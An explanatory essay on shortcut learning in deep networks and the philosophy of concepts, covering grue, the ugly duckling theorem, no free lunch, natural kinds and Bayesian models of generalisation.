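# Whether deep networks generalise through the "right" features

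## What does it mean for a network to use the right features?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cow", by passing numbers through many layers of simple units. The network learns the rule that links the two from examples, not from a programmer, and the rule it learns may not be the one its designers intended. In a well-known example, a classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on, so it works on photographs of cows on grass but can fail when they stand elsewhere.

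*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, tested a commercial recognition service on three photographs of cows. For cattle in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another seaside picture they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are too few to measure the problem, but the paper also reports an experiment with pictures from cameras that photograph passing wildlife at fixed sites in the American Southwest. A network trained at some sites misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those sites and 41.04% of pictures from sites it had never seen, although the species were the same. Cropping each picture to the animal cut both errors by more than half, but the error at new sites was still more than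 double the error at old ones. The scenery around the animal therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Features, environments and shortcuts

A feature is a property of the input that a model computes and can use in its decision, such as the amount of green in a picture or the outline of a pair of horns. A representation is the internal activity that a network produces from an input, and from which later layers or a researcher can read features. A concept is a way of grouping cases that a learner applies to new cases and uses in further prediction or action. A child who has the concept of a cow can recognise cows she has never seen before and predict that they give milk. People need not have a word for the grouping. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, treats some of a network's concepts as intelligible to humans and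 others as not.

An environment is one set of conditions under which data arise, such as one camera site, one hospital or one type of background. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution than the training data. A core feature has the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but fails to predict it in at least one other environment under consideration.

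Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on which distributions are under consideration. If a classifier has to tell cows from camels and will only ever see cows on farms and camels in deserts, the background is a core feature, just as the hump is. The background becomes spurious once we also want the classifier to recognise cows in the desert. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, a survey of how researchers use the word "spurious", point out that no correlation holds under every possible distribution of data, and that papers rarely specify which distributions they mean.

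A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, defines shortcuts as rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging test conditions. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also work on new data from the same distribution. Shortcuts are the rules in this second group that fail to work as intended on out-of-distribution data.

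Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. The network can therefore solve the task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. A simple network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Testing it on more pictures like the original ones could not have shown which rule it had learned. Most people would call shape the intended solution, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is intended "is clearly in the eye of the beholder". Their definition depends on somebody's intention and leaves open what would make that intention correct.

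Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) face the same difficulty in a more formal treatment, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They find three definitions of a shortcut feature in use: it fails when conditions shift, it has no causal link to the label, or tiny deliberate changes to the input can overturn it. They define a feature V as core if, for any two inputs x and x′, V(x) = V(x′) exactly when Y(x) = Y(x′), where Y(x) is the true label of x. This is stricter than stability across environments because the feature must match the labels perfectly.

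Whether feature A is a shortcut relative to feature B depends on pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and agree in the other. Each pair that differs in A and agrees in B scores 1 if the model gives both inputs the same answer and 0 if not, minus 1 if their true labels are the same. S(A) is the average of these scores, and S(B) is the same average for pairs that differ in B and agree in A. A is a shortcut relative to B if S(A) < S(B), and the size of the bias is (S(B) − S(A))/2.

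For example, suppose the true label Y is whether a handwritten digit is below five, and each digit is red or green. A network that classifies by colour alone gives a red 3 and a green 3 different labels, which scores 0 − 1 = −1, and gives a red 3 and a red 8 the same label, which scores 1 − 0 = 1. Its bias is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the maximum. A network that classifies by the digit scores 0 on both kinds of pair and has no bias. This measure is precise, but it requires Y, and whoever supplies Y has already decided the right answer for every input.

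A network can learn to rely on grass when identifying cows because training rewards any feature that lowers its error, whatever that feature's connection to the animal. In older systems, developers wrote code to extract the aspects of the data that they thought mattered. In deep learning, the network learns what to extract through training. It guesses a label for each picture, a loss function measures the gap between the guess and the label, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce that gap. The label "cow" doesn't indicate which pixels show the animal. Sometimes the network still learns the features a developer would have wanted. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a network trained to detect cars that came to represent windows, wheels and car bodies without any instruction to do so. But infinitely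 many rules fit any finite set of examples, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated with "grue", an invented colour word that fits every emerald yet seen. The choice among these rules depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well.

### Four senses of "right"

In 2018 Zech and colleagues reported on a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospitals. It did badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. The network had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and relied heavily on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

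Bell and Wang ask whether this was wrong because the token is irrelevant to the disease (relevance), because the rule fails at new hospitals (generalisability), because no physician would diagnose this way (human-likeness), or because patients might be harmed (harmfulness). They sorted 287 papers by the standard each one applied, and some papers applied more than one. Generalisability appeared in 44%, relevance in 36%, harmfulness in 28% and human-likeness in 18%. Only 4% used a causal definition, which is the textbook meaning of "spurious" in statistics.

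Harmfulness is a moral standard, and a feature can be harmful and perfectly accurate. Relevance is too vague to use as it stands, because a feature may be relevant to a label through the meaning of the label or through the workings of the world. Pulling those two apart gives four senses in which a feature may be the right one:

- It is right by definition if it is what makes the label correct, as having three straight sides makes a figure a triangle.
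- It is right by nature if it marks a division that exists whether or not anyone draws it. Philosophers call such groupings natural kinds, and the chemical elements are the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts them with conventional kinds, whose boundaries we fix ourselves.
- It is right for generalising if it supports good predictions on new cases, in whichever environments matter.
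- It is right by human standards if people use it for the same task.

A cow's shape does not quite satisfy all four criteria, but it seems to, which makes them easy to confuse. Biologists define a cow by its descent, which no photograph shows, and a plastic cow has the shape without the descent. People do rely on shape to recognise cows, though, and it still identifies them when the background changes from pasture to beach. For sweaters and shoes, shape plausibly is part of the definition.

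For any two of these senses, a feature can be right in one and wrong in the other. Greenness is right by definition for the category of green things, but that category is not a natural kind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* lists the Venus flytrap, traffic lights and guacamole among green things, and these share little besides their colour. Human practice can depart from a definition even when people know the definition well. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that educated adults often deny that scalene triangles (those with three unequal sides) are triangles, and that some class 798 as an odd number, including people who can state the rule in full. A network that copied these people would get the arithmetic wrong. Human practice also departs from nature. Every child now has the concept "smartphone", which nobody had a century ago,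 and its boundaries depend on what people do with phones.

Bell and Wang give an example of a feature that predicts well without marking the division in nature that produces the outcome. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon, so a model could predict tides reasonably well from moonlight. But moonlight does not move water, and new street lamps would brighten the harbour without changing the tide.

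A network that looks at eyes separates the two remaining pairs. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. It was right 86.5% of the time on new pictures from the database that supplied its training data, and 78.6% of the time on patients at a specialist eye hospital. Retina specialists cannot readily do this, so the network's features are right for generalising but are not the ones people use. They are not right by definition either, because no definition of sex includes the retina. The drop at the hospital came mostly from eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. Accuracy was 85.4% on the hospital's other eyes, so the features generalised well to those and poorly to the diseased ones.

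Some philosophers would remove "right by nature" from the list. Antirealists about natural kinds, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them, grant that some categories serve us better than others but deny that this is because those categories correspond to real kinds. They therefore need another explanation of why the useful categories are useful. If nature is divided into kinds, we might expect a network that predicts well enough for long enough to find them. We have less reason to expect two good learners to agree if there are no such kinds to find.

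### The argument from shared tasks

Many people in machine learning do expect agreement, at least with us. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reconstructs their reasoning in four steps:

1. Networks can do tasks that only humans could do before, such as classifying videos.
2. Humans do these tasks with concepts. We see images as made up of objects, for instance.
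3. To do the same tasks, networks must have developed the same concepts.
4. Particular parts of the network, such as single units or layers, represent those concepts.

The first problem is step 3, though Freiesleben also rejects the version of step 4 in which single units do the representing. If humans use certain concepts to do a task, a network that does the same task need not use them, unless the task is impossible without them. The stars and moons task, for example, has three solutions, only one of them human. Geirhos and colleagues pass on an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Some researchers now begin from the opposite assumption to step 3. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume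 that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose new words for the machines' concepts. Their assumption is not a finding, so it cannot refute step 3 by itself.

A defender of step 3 could instead make the weaker claim that fewer rules pass as the task gets harder and the tests more varied, until perhaps only the human rule passes. This may be true, but it is an empirical claim about particular tasks and tests, and checking it requires a way to tell when a network has a given concept.

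According to Freiesleben, a part of a model represents a learned concept if the part is active when the model processes instances of the concept, and if removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. The part may be a single unit or a combination of many. For example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if without it the network can no longer solve ordinary sums that it used to solve.

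The second condition matters most, because it is easy to find units that are active when a concept is present. In one well-known image classifier, researchers matched as many as 37 units to the concept "airplane". In a follow-up study, deleting units of this sort reduced performance on the affected class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units do not represent the concepts people had assigned to them. It is weaker evidence that the network as a whole lacks those concepts, because the network might spread a concept over so many units that deleting one has little effect.

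On step 3, he concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He argues that they learn something general because a network trained on one task can often be adapted to another with little new data, which would fail if it had learned only the quirks of its first dataset. This does not show that the concepts it learned are human. For that he relies on a method by Been Kim and colleagues, which takes examples of a concept from a person and measures whether shifting the network's internal activity towards that concept changes its answers. In one image classifier, colours such as red influenced the recognition of fire engines. The method can only find concepts that somebody thought to supply, and it can give a concept the wrong name. If every basketball in the examples is orange and nothing else is, it may detect "orange" under the name of "basketball".

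The evidence that networks learn non-human concepts is their sensitivity to non-robust features, which predict the label but can be reversed by a change to the input too small for people to notice. A network that had learned all and only human concepts would not change its classification from panda to gibbon because of noise invisible to humans. Freiesleben guesses that, for pure prediction, there are many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones that they do. He calls this speculation, and nobody has a way to count concepts. The retina photographs show that there are at least some useful concepts that people do not use.

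## Can logic or the facts of nature single out the correct concept?

If there are useful concepts that people do not use, choosing among concepts requires some standard other than human habit. The obvious candidates are logic and nature. One of two rival concepts might be logically defective in itself, or only one might match real divisions in nature. Philosophers have tested both ideas, mostly with examples about emeralds and ducks.

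### Green and grue

Goodman introduced "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The definition uses a future date t, such as 1 January 2036. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. An emerald in a shop window today is grue because it is green, and an emerald that miners first dig up in 2040 will be grue if it is blue.

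Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. They were all examined before t, so they were also all grue, and the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Under the first hypothesis, the first emerald examined in 2036 will be green, while under the second it will be blue. Examining more emeralds before t doesn't help, because each green one supports both hypotheses.

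This is a problem for any rule of induction that depends only on the form of an inference. "All observed Fs have been G, so the next F will be G" supports both predictions, and they can't both be true. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Goodman's problem remains even if we assume it will, because the emeralds of 2036 will resemble the old ones either way, in being green if they are green and in being grue if they are blue.

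Goodman also gave examples that use ordinary predicates. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to expect that the next piece will too. But learning that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to expect the same of the next man, even though the inference has the same form. Goodman called predicates that support such predictions "projectible", and asked what makes them so. The stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues raises the same question without an invented word, since classifying by shape and classifying by location both fit every training picture and give different answers only on later ones.

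The usual complaint about grue is that its definition mentions a date. Goodman replies with a companion word, "bleen", which applies to an object if it is blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would define our word "green" as "grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t". To them, our word would be the one that mentions a date. The translation works equally well in both directions, so the form of the definitions can't show which pair of words is basic.

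Richard Swinburne tried to choose between "green" and "grue" by asking how people apply the words. We can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but we need the date to tell whether it is grue. He called green a qualitative predicate and grue a locational one, and advised using the qualitative one when the two lead to conflicting predictions. This is a real difference between the words as we use them, but the test assumes that our eyes will respond to green things after t as they did before. If our eyes responded to grueness instead, a stone that looked the same before and after t would be grue both times, and we would need the date to tell whether it was green. We have learned by induction that our eyes don't work like this.

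Another answer appeals to what would have happened if nobody had looked. The emeralds in the shop window would still have been green, but they would not have been grue, because an unobserved green stone isn't grue. The sample is therefore biased for anyone generalising about grue, since observing the stones is part of what made them grue. The imaginary speakers can reply that, on their view, the stones would have stayed grue and their greenness depends on observation. *Counterfactuals and Grue* distinguishes two ways of arguing that the cases are symmetrical and argues that both fail, for different reasons. Even if that defence succeeds, the answer relies on knowing that looking at an emerald does not affect its colour, which is a fact about emeralds that logic alone could not have supplied.

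Some philosophers use the symmetry to argue against Goodman. A believer in grue must say what happens at t to everything connected with colour, such as the wavelengths of light and the chemistry of the crystals. If she leaves these unchanged, she must explain why stones dug up after t are blue when their chemistry is the same. If she redefines everything to match, including every measurement and sensation, the two sides may be describing the same world in different vocabularies. This is a good reply for anyone who already knows some physics, but it doesn't help a learner that has only a list of stones and their colours.

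Goodman's own answer was that when two hypotheses fit the same evidence but conflict, we should keep the one whose predicate is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or other words for the same things, in more past predictions. "Green" is therefore preferred to "grue", which nobody has used in past predictions. This rule still allows new words, because they can inherit entrenchment from related older ones.

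Unlike most answers to the riddle, entrenchment gives a verdict that somebody could check. But the verdict is odd, because people would have got the same predictions right with "grue" as they did with "green", so "green" wins only because people happened to use it. Goodman accepted this. He held that a category is right because it is entrenched, and not the other way round. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that the theory is inadequate as a solution. At the least, the theory makes the concept that is right for generalising depend on the concept that is right by human standards, so a community with a long history of saying "grue" would be right to expect blue emeralds.

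### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed that logic can't measure similarity either. Green emeralds seem more alike than a mixture of green and blue ones, but a learner can't use logic alone to work out which new cases are most similar and extend a label to them. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) presents a theorem that covers both grue and his earlier puzzle about the ugly duckling.

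That puzzle is easy to work through with two yes/no attributes. Let a bird be white or brown, and long-necked or short-necked. There are four kinds of bird:

- swan: white and long-necked
- farm duck: white and short-necked
- goose: brown and long-necked
- wild duck: brown and short-necked

A grouping is any selection from these four kinds, including all of them and none of them. Each kind is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groupings. Now take any two kinds and count the groupings that contain both. The two chosen kinds have to be in, and each of the other two can be in or out, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4. The argument never mentions which two kinds we chose, so the answer is the same for every pair. Here are the four groupings for a pair that looks similar and for a pair that doesn't:

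| Swan and farm duck | Swan and wild duck |
|---|---|
| white | white and long-necked, or brown and short-necked |
| white or long-necked | brown or long-necked |
| white or short-necked | white or short-necked |
| any bird | any bird |

Four more groupings contain only the first bird of a pair, four contain only the second, and four contain neither. If similarity is the number of groupings two birds share divided by the number that contain at least one of them, every pair has a similarity of 4/12, or one third. With n kinds there are 2ⁿ groupings, and any two kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, which again gives one third, so by this measure an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two different swans are to each other.

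Hardly anyone believes this, and the obvious objection is that the first entry in the right-hand column, "white and long-necked, or brown and short-necked", looks like a combination of two attributes. But if we call that entry "matched" and treat it as basic, "long-necked" becomes the combination, because a bird is long-necked if it is white and matched, or brown and unmatched. The choice affects which birds count as neighbours. A swan differs from a wild duck in both colour and neck length, and from a goose in only one of them. If the attributes are colour and matchedness instead, the swan differs from the goose in both and from the wild duck in only one.

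Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* examines whether a more selective theory of properties could avoid the conclusion. If there are no geese, and we exclude groupings that contain no actual bird, we lose two of the sixteen. Neither contained any of the remaining birds, so every pair still scores one third. If instead only the four complete descriptions, such as "white and long-necked", count as properties, the theory has too few properties rather than too many. Each bird has exactly one, so the similarity between any two kinds is zero.

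David Armstrong's theory, one of the most influential, lies in between. It accepts "white and long-necked" as a property if "white" and "long-necked" are properties and something has both. It rejects "white or long-necked". Blumson takes up an argument by John Bacon that this theory collapses:

1. Suppose "white" and "long-necked" are both properties of some swan. Then "white and long-necked" is a property too.
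2. Being white is logically equivalent to being "white, or white and long-necked".
3. That is an "or" of two properties, which the theory allows only if the two are really the same property. So "white" is the same property as "white and long-necked".
4. By the same steps, "long-necked" is the same property as "white and long-necked", and so the same property as "white".

On this theory, no bird has more than one property, and different kinds of bird share none. The argument assumes that logically equivalent descriptions stand for the same property, but Armstrong accepts this.

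Blumson proposes keeping all the groupings but giving them different weights. He assigns each property a degree of "peculiarity" from 0 to 1, and its weight is 1 minus that number. If nothing can have two properties at once, the peculiarity of having one or the other must be at least the sum of their separate peculiarities. It can be more than the sum because "yellow or purple" should count for less than "red or orange", even if the four colours are equally natural individually. The rule implies that "white and long-necked" weighs at least as much as "white", and that "white or long-necked" weighs no more than "white".

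These constraints are sensible, but they don't settle the weights, because they refer only to logical relations such as "or" and "entails", which apply to neck length and matchedness in the same way. For any permitted weighting that gives neck length more weight than matchedness, another permitted weighting swaps the two. Blumson leaves open whether the weights that a measure of similarity needs should reflect what matters to us, as Goodman thought, or an objective naturalness, as David Lewis thought.

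### No free lunch

Counting every grouping once is itself a choice of weights. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem shows how equal weighting affects learning. His paper *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) considers a learner that sees some inputs with their correct labels and then has to label unseen inputs. In the simplest version, there are finitely many inputs and labels, the training data has no errors, and the score counts only wrong answers on the unseen inputs. When every possible rule linking inputs to labels has equal weight, all learners have the same average score.

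The four birds show why. Suppose a learner knows that swans and farm ducks are both labelled "yes". Four of the sixteen possible rules still fit, because geese and wild ducks can each be "yes" or "no". Whatever the learner guesses for those two birds, one of the four rules makes both guesses right, two make one guess right, and one makes both wrong, so the average is one right answer out of two. A learner that follows the pattern and says "yes" twice gets the same average as one that goes against it and says "no" twice.

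The theorem gives equal weight to all rules, which makes each label independent of all the others, like a series of coin flips. Examples then carry no information about new cases, so nobody can learn from them. The theorem does not show that our world is like this, so it does not follow that no learning method is better than any other in practice, as people sometimes conclude.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real problems are very far from a uniform random draw from all possible problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. There are few short programs, so they can produce few of the possible sets of labels. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign yes/no labels to 1,000 pictures,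 but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits. If every assignment were equally likely, the chance of getting one that such a program could produce from the pictures would be less than 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. But a network that predicts the labels well provides a way to compress them, and networks often do this on real datasets. Goldblum and colleagues also conclude that the simplicity real problems share lets one kind of learner succeed on many of them. Networks designed for images, for example, could also learn from tables of data that had nothing to do with images.

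This is a convincing reply to anyone who uses the theorem to argue that general-purpose learning is impossible, but it helps less in choosing between concepts. The claim that real problems are simple is an induction from the problems people have looked at so far, not a truth of logic. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a large dataset but can decide a close choice between green and grue if one language has a short word for green and the other has a short word for grue. More than one simple rule may also fit the data. A Bayesian prior that favours short rules would not favour shape over location for stars and moons, because location is at least as short a rule.

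### Can nature supply the weights?

Realists about kinds think that the missing weights come from the world. On a realist theory, one concept is privileged, but the theory is useful to a learner only if it also helps the learner find out which one.

W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that any creature that learns must start with some standard of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without such a standard, every new stimulus would be equally similar to the old ones, as in Watanabe's theorem. Quine thought the human standard works so well because of natural selection, since creatures with a poor sense of similarity made poor predictions and tended to die before they could reproduce.

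Natural selection plausibly explains why our sense of similarity has worked so far, but it doesn't justify preferring green to grue. All our ancestors lived before t, so a creature that expected grue would have survived just as well. Selection also shaped our sense of similarity for problems such as finding food, so it may not suit chemistry. Quine knew this, and thought that scientists improve on their innate standard by trial and error. Colour, for instance, is vivid to us but matters little in most of physics.

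Quine also found it hard to say what a kind is. He considered defining a kind as a set whose members resemble each other more than any outsider resembles all of them. Goodman had already found a counterexample in the set of everything that is red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden. This set fits the definition, but nobody would call it a kind. For a learner, Quine's theory amounts to the advice to start with some standard of similarity and revise it when it fails. The theory does not specify which standard to start with, and the advice would be the same for a creature with different senses.

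David Lewis's theory is more ambitious. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis grants that there is a property for every set of things, however odd. "Because properties are so abundant, they are undiscriminating," he writes (quoted in Blumson). But a small minority of properties, such as charge and mass, are perfectly natural, and Lewis expects physics to list them. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how directly we can define them in terms of these. Goodman's translations between green and grue still work in both directions, but green is closer to the natural properties. Lewis also uses this difference to explain why our word "green" means green and not grue, even though both meanings fit everything we have said so far.

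If Lewis is right, there is a fact about which concept is privileged, whether or not anyone knows it, but it is unclear how a learner would discover it. Physicists learn about charge and mass by generalising from experiments, and a grue-like version of charge, which behaves differently after t, would fit every experiment to date. They reject that version because they already consider it unnatural. The theory is also hard to apply to anything larger than a particle. Blumson cites Jonathan Schaffer's objection that ordinary objects don't typically resemble each other in their fundamental physical properties. Definitions of "cow" and "cow or pasture" in terms of charges and masses would both be too long for anyone to write down, so nobody can check whether the first is shorter.

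Hilary Putnam held a related view about what words refer to. He imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, and concluded that the liquid would not be water, whatever the people there called it. On this view, according to Hampton's *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (2024), someone who thinks that snakes are slimy has the right concept of a snake, because her word refers to the right animals, but has a false belief about them. So a person can have the right concept in this sense and still be wrong about how to recognise its instances. This may be a good theory of meaning, but it gives a learner that has to sort things by their appearance even less guidance than Lewis's view does.

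Richard Boyd's theory is the most useful in practice. According to Boyd, many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. No single property is essential, and borderline cases are normal. Cows, for example, inherit horns, hooves and udders together, so we can predict some of these properties from the others. P. D. Magnus has objected that electrons are a natural kind but not such a cluster. The theory may therefore describe only some natural kinds, but it fits animal species well, for which Boyd mainly developed it.

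A learner who follows Boyd should look for the mechanism behind a correlation and for other places where that mechanism operates. This helps with cows on beaches. Farmers use fences to keep cows on grass, and a fence is as real a mechanism as inheritance, but only inheritance still operates when the cow is on a beach. Boyd's advice therefore depends on where the learner expects to encounter cows, as does the line between core and spurious features. A photograph also doesn't usually show the mechanism, so the learner would have to get that knowledge from experiments or from pictures taken in many places.

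### When several classifications are equally factual

Biology suggests that nature has more than one set of divisions, which makes realism harder to use. Blumson quotes James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who call a classification of living things by overall similarity "hopeless", because a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee all share and lack infinitely many characteristics. Biologists therefore define a species by particular relations between organisms, and they choose different ones. The biological species concept, associated with Ernst Mayr, defines a species as a group of populations that can interbreed with each other but not with outsiders. Phylogenetic concepts define it by its separate line of descent, usually marked by a distinctive trait. Ecological concepts define it by its way of life.

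Whether two kinds of cattle are one species can depend on whether we define a species by interbreeding or by descent. Zebu, the humped cattle of South Asia, and the humpless cattle of Europe come from wild populations that separated hundreds of thousands of years ago, and people domesticated them separately. They also interbreed readily and have fertile calves. This makes them one species by the interbreeding definition, but there is a good case for two based on descent, and taxonomists disagree over whether to give zebu their own species name. Both sides can agree on the hump, the ancestry and the fertility of the calves, and no further observation of cattle would show that either side had made a mistake about the animals.

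The better classification depends on what someone wants to predict. A breeder who wants to know whether a gene can spread from one herd to another should ask which animals interbreed. A farmer who wants cattle that tolerate heat should ask about ancestry, because zebu generally tolerate heat better than other cattle. The interbreeding concept can't be used to classify bacteria, which reproduce without mating. The philosopher John Dupré calls his version of this view "promiscuous realism". He holds that there are many real divisions and that they cut across one another. The conjecture that different learners will converge on the same "natural abstractions" would have to allow for these overlapping divisions.

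A realist who thinks there is a single correct species concept could reply that one of these concepts will turn out to be more fundamental as biology advances, much as chemists came to define elements by atomic number. But this looks less likely for species, because biologists already understand both interbreeding and descent well, and they still disagree after discovering most of the relevant facts.

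Experts sometimes have to settle such questions by decision. Hampton gives the example of Pluto, which stopped being a planet in 2006 after the International Astronomical Union voted to change the definition of "planet". The vote changed which objects the word refers to, but not Pluto itself or anybody's measurements of it. Hampton adds that words whose reference depends on experts in this way are relatively rare in everyday life. Most concepts get their validity from the social world, where people adjust the boundaries as circumstances change. Lawmakers, for instance, have to decide which rules should apply to electric scooters, and facts about scooters don't determine the answer. For labels of this kind, a search for the natural division is unlikely to find one.

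Classification is still not arbitrary. Nobody defends treating all cattle born on a Tuesday as a species, because knowing that an animal belongs to that group would not help a breeder or farmer predict anything about its calves.

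## What makes a concept useful to a learner that must generalise?

We can see that "cattle born on a Tuesday" is a useless category even if we haven't settled whether natural kinds exist. Usefulness might therefore be the standard we want for concepts. On this view, a concept is correct if it supports the predictions and actions its user needs.

In *Concept-metacognition*, Shea compares concepts to physical tools, which suit some jobs better than others. Suppose someone cracks open a hazelnut and likes the taste. She can file this discovery under "hazelnut" or "physical object", since the thing is both. If she chooses "physical object", she will expect stones and spoons to taste good too. "Hazelnut" is the better concept for predicting taste, though "physical object" is better for predicting what will fall when dropped. Shea adds that we also use concepts to communicate, and that a concept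 full of idiosyncratic information is unreliable for that.

A learner needs some experience of nuts and stones to know which concept will work. If it has only one example, it needs some other way to decide how far to extend what it has learned.

### Generalising from one example

A bird that eats a berry of a certain shade and finds it good will probably eat another of nearly the same shade, but is less likely to eat a much darker one. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) proposed that the probability of carrying a response over from one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, so if one step away halves the probability, a second step halves it again.

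Distance here is psychological, meaning that researchers place stimuli close together in a space when a learner treats them alike. Two shades can differ greatly in wavelength and still be close together in this space.

*Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) summarises how Shepard derived the curve from an assumption about the learner. The learner takes the first stimulus to lie in a "consequential" region, where everything has the same consequence, but doesn't know where the region begins or ends. In the berry example, the shades lie on a line and the good ones occupy a stretch s units long. If the tried shade is equally likely to be anywhere in that stretch, the chance that the stretch also covers a shade d units darker is (s − d)/s, or zero if d is greater than s.

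Since s is unknown, the learner has to average over the possible lengths. If lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units are equally likely, the chance that a new berry is good is 48% at a distance of one unit, 21% at two and 6% at three. The curve falls steeply and then flattens. If the probability of each length s is proportional to s × e^(−s/m), where m is a constant, the average chance at distance d is exactly e^(−d/m), Shepard's exponential curve.

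The law seems to hold beyond simple laboratory stimuli (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2024, *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*). But it can predict generalisation only from a space of similarities, which researchers construct from the learner's responses. A creature that judged birds by colour and "matchedness", the artificial attribute from the ugly duckling example, could obey the law perfectly. The law therefore describes how a learner generalises given its sense of similarity, but not whether that sense is a good one.

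### The number game

A learner with several examples can do better than measure distances. Tenenbaum showed this in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* with a game in which a computer program accepts some whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. Eight people saw one or more numbers that the program accepted, and rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others.

After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two close to certain and everything else close to impossible. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they expected other numbers of about the same size.

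Tenenbaum explains all three patterns with Bayes' rule. The learner gives each candidate concept a prior probability, then multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the examples if that concept is correct. If the program picks its examples at random from a concept with k members, each example has probability 1/k, and n examples have probability (1/k)ⁿ. Every example that fits both a small concept and a large one therefore makes the small one more probable relative to the large one, which Tenenbaum calls the size principle.

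There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the likelihood of "powers of two" is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times that of "even numbers", because four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two. After 16 alone, the ratio is only about 8 to 1, so several concepts remain plausible and the learner averages their predictions. This is why people's ratings were spread widely after one example and concentrated after four.

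The size principle has no reason to stop at "powers of two", however:

| Concept | Members up to 100 | Likelihood after 16, relative to "powers of two" | Likelihood after 16, 8, 2 and 64, relative to "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.12 | 0.0002 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

The last concept in the table contains exactly the four examples. The narrowest concept that fits a set of examples is always the set itself, and a learner that adopted it would never generalise. The prior has to prevent this. Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 candidate concepts, of which 5,050 are ranges such as "16 to 23" and the other 33 are simple mathematical properties. "Powers of two except 32" isn't on the list, so its prior probability is zero. The model excludes concepts like grue in the same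 way.

A prior of zero is arguably too low for "powers of two except 32". If twenty random examples were all powers of two and none was 32, they would be (6/5)²⁰, or about 38, times as likely under that concept as under "powers of two", and a sensible learner would begin to doubt that 32 belonged. A small prior would allow for this, but someone would still have to decide how small it should be and which concepts should get it.

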